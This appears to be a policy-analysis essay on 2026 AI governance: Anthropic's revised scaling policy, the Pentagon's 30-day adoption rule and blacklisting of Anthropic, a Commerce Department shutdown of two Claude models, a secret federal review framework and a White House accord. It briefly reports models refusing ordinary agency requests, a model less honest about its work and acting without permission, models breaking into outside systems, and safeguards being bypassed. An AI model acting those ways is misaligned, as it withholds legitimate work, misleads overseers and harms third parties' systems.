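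Anthropic's promise seems to have changed the safeguards on its models more than their release dates. The policy was less empty than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, had always considered it. Karnofsky credits it with making the models harder to misuse for biological and chemical weapons than they would otherwise have been, because staff in many departments had to treat this as a requirement, but his account of the policy's effects does not include a postponed release.

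The promise may also have distorted the company's assessments. A company that both measures its models and decides when to release them can avoid a pause by adjusting either the measurements or the release date. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds, since crossing one could have forced a pause, though he does not think the company's judgements were unreasonable. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a lower threshold, for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

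Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome Risk Reports on internal models. They still worry that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They say that if competition really makes restraint impossible for one company, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They suggest it could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability.

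Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop an unworkable promise but should answer for having made it. Mowshowitz takes a similar view and no longer accepts the word "commitment" from the company. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts the company.

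## Military and state demands for fast adoption

Governments also press AI companies for speed, mostly as customers. On 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the latest AI models into military use within 30 days of their public release. He gave the order in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025. He also gave officials 180 days to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services.

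### How the 30-day target reaches suppliers

Hegseth made the target "a primary procurement criterion", so officials choosing between models should favour companies that can deliver updates quickly. A company has to supply a version for secure government networks, and the department has to approve it. For example, cloud companies and the department's own staff test new versions of Anthropic's Claude before the Pentagon uses them in operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that starts this work on launch day will probably miss the deadline, so companies need to prepare the military version alongside the public one.

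However, the 30 days start only when the company releases the model. A lab that was running late could meet the target by holding back the public version until the military version was ready. In principle, the rule could delay a launch as easily as speed it up, though there is no public example of either.

The memorandum also makes suppliers easier to replace. Hegseth told programme managers to build systems so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. A supplier that objects to a contract term or wants another month for safety tests therefore knows that the Pentagon can turn to a rival, if the rival's model is about as good.

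### Two million users in a week

The most visible result so far is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that it had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million six months later. She describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which other reports do not. The total was almost 1.7 million in early July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

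By late September, more than two million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is about two thirds of the staff, a larger share than the share of US employees Gallup found using AI even a few times a year. About half a million were "power users", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

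ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform about eight weeks later than planned, in a year when the department's leader had made speed the first priority. In June it was due in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but officials did not announce it, together with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was available to the public throughout the delay.

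Hegseth's memorandum lists GenAI.mil as an "enterprise" project, separate from the warfighting and intelligence projects, which include AI agents for battle management. The user figures are good evidence that office staff have taken up AI quickly, but they don't show how fast it is reaching weapons or battle plans.

### Anthropic refuses two uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

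That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, allowing all lawful uses would permit harmful surveillance that legislators have not yet considered.

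Michael's side also had a practical complaint. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, defends the government on similar grounds, objecting to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Both sides accepted that somebody must set limits, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may add its own to those already in law.

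On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its weaker scaling policy, Amodei met Hegseth. The policy does not appear in the court's account of the meeting, so the timing may be a coincidence. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said none of his many other vendors had ever raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or else might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

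Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours the State Department, the General Services Administration and other agencies began to follow Trump's order, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was doing the same. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

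OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. His description warrants some caution because he had just lost the business to OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and the maker of Grok now all supply GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" to join that platform, so the others have probably accepted the same or similar wording.

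One rival willing to accept the terms was enough to weaken Anthropic's position. The company made a similar argument for dropping its promise to pause, but in this case it held out alone.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing and upheld that designation on 25 September.

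| Measure | Effect | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Ends all federal use of Anthropic's products | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Bars them from any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under a 2010 procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
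| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had justified the designation by suggesting that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. Officials' actions also suggested that they did not believe the accusation. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security, and the day after it, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to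 choose another supplier.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas traced the designation to the contract terms that Anthropic had refused to relax. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, but training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, but Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

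The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had made clear which threats it had in mind.

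On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

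*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and creates uncertainty for other contractors. If refusing a contract term can lead to a supply-chain risk designation, a company that refuses risks more than losing the contract.

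### What the dispute cost, and what it did not change

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reported, but the evidence in Lin's order is more modest. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic with doubts or fears. The "multiple billions" in the order are a forecast of the 2026 revenue Anthropic would lose if all the measures took full effect, and Lin's injunction prevented most of them from doing so.

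Lin does not list a delayed model among the harms. On 7 April, five weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced a limited release of its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos by about the middle of April. The president had told the whole government to stop using Anthropic, yet parts of it were among the new model's early users. Lin's March injunction made this legally possible, but the agencies must also have wanted the model.

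Because of the dispute, staff at several agencies lost access to Claude within days, and it never became available on GenAI.mil alongside the other three. The department wanted the best models as fast as possible, but its leader cared more about the terms of use, so it removed a model he had praised three days earlier.

### China's targets for 2027 and 2030

China's government has set AI adoption targets for its whole economy. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public administration, and ministries and provinces must turn it into their own programmes.

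Progress is hard to judge because the State Council did not explain how to calculate the percentage. The closest official figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center, which counts people who use generative AI. It counted 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population, and 602 million in December, or 42.8 per cent. If the share kept growing by 6.3 percentage points every half-year, it would reach 68 per cent by the end of 2027. But these figures include a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and exclude a factory run by AI agents, so China could meet its target by one measure and miss it by another.

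Hegseth's rule is narrower than the Chinese plan but stricter in one way, because it gives one department a deadline for each new model. The Chinese plan concerns how many people and organisations use AI, and older or cheaper models count as much as the newest. This suits China because its developers release capable open-weight models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government tells labs when to launch their models.

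### The race with China as a reason for speed

Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". He thinks models improve so quickly that a force using last year's is at a disadvantage, and that the side that gives its soldiers a system first also learns first how to fight with it. He therefore accepts that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Michael has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

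Trump applies the argument to the whole industry. In July he told CNBC that the country in first place would win the race, that the United States was "substantially number one", and that AI needed some guard rails but as few as possible (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Bolt, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development that same month by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported.

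Stanley's objection is a serious argument against the United States slowing down alone, much like the reason Anthropic gave for not pausing alone. It does not apply to a rule that also binds China, though such a rule would need a way to verify China's compliance. Trump's remarks are also incomplete, because a country with a substantial lead has time for some weeks of extra testing unless the lead would disappear in that time. Hegseth's memorandum contains no estimate of how fast it might. If the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely, which is the premise of the Chinese plan, being a few months ahead with the best model is worth less than Trump suggests.

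The argument against Hegseth's approach is that untested systems can make a military weaker. Commanders plan around the tools they have, so a tool that fails in battle may do more damage than not having it, and an enemy who discovers the weakness can exploit it. Hegseth told officials to remove obstacles to rapid fielding in areas including testing and certification, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive tests that only the department's own rules require. Thirty days is a short time to find faults the developer missed. OpenAI discovered before release that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its work than its predecessor and more likely to carry on without permission, but if it hadn't, military testers would have had only a month to notice.

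Two of the judges who ruled for the Pentagon made remarks that support this reply. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government has conceded that the same is true of other models. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to test Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok just as carefully before relying on them in combat.

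Neither side has much evidence from the field. There is no public case of a military failure caused by the 30-day target or of a battle won because a model arrived in one month instead of six, and most such cases would be secret. Hegseth's memorandum applies the same target to office work and to weapons that act without human approval. The case for speed is strongest for office work, where a soldier can correct a bad summary, and weakest for those weapons, one of the two uses Anthropic refused.

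### Faster use without an earlier release

A state can speed up AI adoption by buying AI, training staff and cutting paperwork. To set a lab's launch date, it would need power over a model the lab has not yet released, and neither the Pentagon's memorandum nor the Chinese plan claims that power. Even Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act concerned the terms on which he could use an existing model.

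Large government contracts may indirectly influence launch dates by rewarding labs that always have something new to deliver. But civilian demand probably matters more to a frontier lab's timetable. The Pentagon paid Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, while the company forecast billions in lost revenue, most of which would have come from other customers.

The public had little say in these decisions. Hegseth imposed the 30-day target and the "any lawful use" clause by memorandum, without a vote in Congress, and the courts considered only whether he and Trump had the legal authority to punish a supplier for refusing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to decide when two of Anthropic's models could be on the market, which the Pentagon had not attempted.

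## The US government forces two Anthropic models offline and starts reviewing releases

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which the government would review new models only if their developers agreed. But on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and most customers could not use them again until 1 July. Two weeks into the shutdown, OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

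### From the order to the restoration

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The general public could wait longer than 30 days, since the release to partners comes first.

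The length of the review had been in dispute. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) recounts that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed the event. Trump eventually signed without a public ceremony. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier, on his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

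Some models were already going through government tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of work with US agencies on pre-release testing. A less reliable source, AI CERTs' *White House Advances AI Governance With Frontier Model Controls*, also mentions testing deals from May 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. As with the later 5.2 versions, anybody could use Fable, while Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The government's framework did not exist yet, but in the weeks before the launch US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to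 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It did not specify the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models late that evening. Its older models stayed available. The administration had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

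On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter, which allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. Bove counts more than 100 such partners among US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter against the weakness that had worried officials. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

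Lutnick attached conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

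### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A chip maker that receives one can stop selling to the named customer and keep its other customers.

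The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Giving a French engineer in Ohio access to the models counted as an export. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could comply immediately only by blocking access for everyone.

The letter was therefore also less powerful than it looked, because it did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. A lab that verified its customers' citizenship could have kept its domestic service running, although it would still have had to keep the model away from its foreign staff and would have lost its customers abroad. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over those customers a "kill switch".

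The legal basis was untested. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

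Mayer Brown questions this reasoning on several grounds. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its trained parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. And a rule aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence services does not obviously justify requiring a licence for Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

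### A security finding or a grudge

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. According to Hellard's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly talked to US officials, but more about frontier models in general than about Anthropic. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it had little to gain from a shutdown.

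Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It said that several weaker models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same results in its own tests. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". With its main product offline, Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but competitors and officials could check its claim about the other models.

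The model's capabilities gave officials a better argument than the report itself did. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. If researchers could get past the filters within days and reach something harmless, someone else might later reach something dangerous. A similar weakness would matter less in a less capable model, even if the first results looked identical. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

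Others suspected the administration was acting on a grudge. By June it had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the view that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Some details fit this explanation. The letter named only Anthropic's models, and it covered Mythos 5 even though the reported weakness was in Fable's filters and Mythos was available only to chosen defenders. The conditions for lifting the controls also went well beyond fixing that weakness.

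But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit its new model. It also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, in return for a better filter and promises of cooperation that the company was largely willing to make anyway. An administration that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the controls much longer. A real worry about hacking probably prompted the letter, and the feud may have made officials quicker to send it.

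Other departments had no formal chance to object. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter, even one that imposes a licence requirement.

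Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both the original and the improved safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Officials could agree that the safeguards were strong and still consider them too weak for this model, but a review by several departments would have required someone to make that case in writing.

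Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. Anthropic had made a similar complaint on the first night. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

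### OpenAI gives up an open launch

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Anthropic's partners regain access, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch" that day. Developers rarely say what release they had planned, for when, and who changed it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The government therefore delayed the public release by at least twelve days.

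OpenAI had received only a request, so it could have refused. It said agreeing was the quickest route to wider availability, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI's executives could see what might happen if they refused.

RANE, a political risk analysis company, warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. An outage of twelve or nineteen days is too short to have much effect on who builds the best model. The greater danger for American companies is probably that foreign customers will start looking for suppliers whose models the US government cannot take offline.

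### A framework the public cannot read

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to discuss the voluntary framework. They agreed to the framework, and the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

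The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes the review period as at least 30 days, but the June order and Nolan's account both make 30 days the maximum.

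During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where the company's own employees have only limited access to it. Unlike in an ordinary delay, a lab that followed this rule could make little use of its new model for research while it waited. But labs submit models only when they are close to launch, so their staff may already have been using them for weeks or months.

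Smaller developers and those that publish open-weight models have complaints about the framework. It appears to exempt open-weight models, which spares their makers a review. But some of them fear that customers will come to prefer closed models with the government's approval, and companies working with open weights could not find out whether they were allowed to submit a model at all. Only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the rules. The exemption also seems to cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

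Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. The hacking tests themselves should stay secret, because publishing them could show attackers what to look for and help developers tune a model to pass. Those reasons don't apply to how long the review lasts, who conducts it or on what grounds officials may ask for a delay. The Center for American Progress reports that several senators wrote to the administration for details.

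### Is this licensing?

The June order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics as politically different as the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute nevertheless describe the result as licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, does too, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

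A separate article on Just Security makes the opposing case on legal grounds. It argues that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without a supporting statute, and that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt. The events of June weaken the claim about courts. Commerce cited a statute, the export control law, and the shutdown lasted only eighteen days before the department revoked its own directive, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. An order of doubtful legality can achieve its purpose in that time, while a lawsuit is still in its early stages.

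The denial is also limited to "this section" of the order, and another clause preserves every power that departments already hold under other laws. The order therefore left Commerce's export powers unchanged.

| What a licensing system usually has | US practice after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A duty to apply before release | None; developers submit models voluntarily |
| Published criteria | None; the hacking threshold may be classified and the framework is unpublished |
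| Power to stop a release | Indirect, by requiring a licence for foreign users |
| A penalty for skipping the review | None in the order, but Commerce may respond with export controls |
| A way to challenge a refusal | No published procedure; companies and customers can sue |

Kessler came close to confirming the critics' reading. When Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him how the government could compel the next lab to come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Labs therefore have to treat the voluntary review as nearly compulsory.

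For the leading American closed models, the critics' description is mostly right. OpenAI had a finished model and a launch date but waited for officials to agree. The description fits the rest of the industry poorly, since small developers and publishers of open-weight models have no one to apply to. It also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is, because a licensing authority has to apply its criteria to each applicant, whereas Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Nobody outside the process can tell how many later releases the government delayed, or whether it treated Anthropic like its competitors.

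The secrecy makes favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center gives no evidence that this has happened. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do that. The power would come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

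### The accord of 29 September

After several labs' models broke into outside systems over the summer, Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Anthropic's Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

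The text takes up one page, with the signatures on a second. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of what follows. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
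2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These are sensible arrangements, and the first directly addresses the summer's break-ins. The third is weaker than the word "independent" suggests. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a lab could pass by meeting a low standard it set for itself. The signatories did not agree on a capability at which they would stop, a minimum period for testing or a rule that a bad audit delays a launch. If the accord slows anyone down, it will be because the checks take time.

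The companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, and they acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu reported. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

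The same administration had shut down one signatory's models in June and delayed another's. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance said on the day of the accord that the government preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But the government kept its export powers, so the companies were promising to police themselves under an administration that could still intervene whenever it chose.

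### One senator blocks a bill

Congress could have replaced this arrangement with a law. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September, bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

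That day Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried a faster way to make reviews mandatory. He asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

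One objection doesn't show how the other 98 senators would have voted. Warner must have known that the request would probably fail, and it gave him a public contrast with the White House ceremony. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the ceremony, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By contrast, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman whose proposal has co-sponsors in both parties, argued in August for a civilian agency to oversee frontier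 AI, so that the public can see and question its decisions.

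## Open-weight models from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights, or trained parameters, of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 matched scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached a little over four months earlier, according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. Anyone with suitable computers could now run such a model or sell access to it. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would bring some of its own releases forward.

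### What R1 changed at OpenAI

Altman made that promise on X on 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but R1 did not change the release date. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had posted that o3-mini was finished and would launch in about two weeks, and it launched exactly two weeks after that post.

R1 may have affected who got o3-mini. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get it too, whereas OpenAI had kept its earlier reasoning models for paying customers. The larger o3, which OpenAI had first shown in December, was supposed to follow shortly after o3-mini, but Epoch AI gives its release date as 16 April. Altman's promise may have referred to something smaller, such as Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports, which OpenAI launched on 2 February without having announced a date.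 No known change to a release date confirms that he kept the promise.

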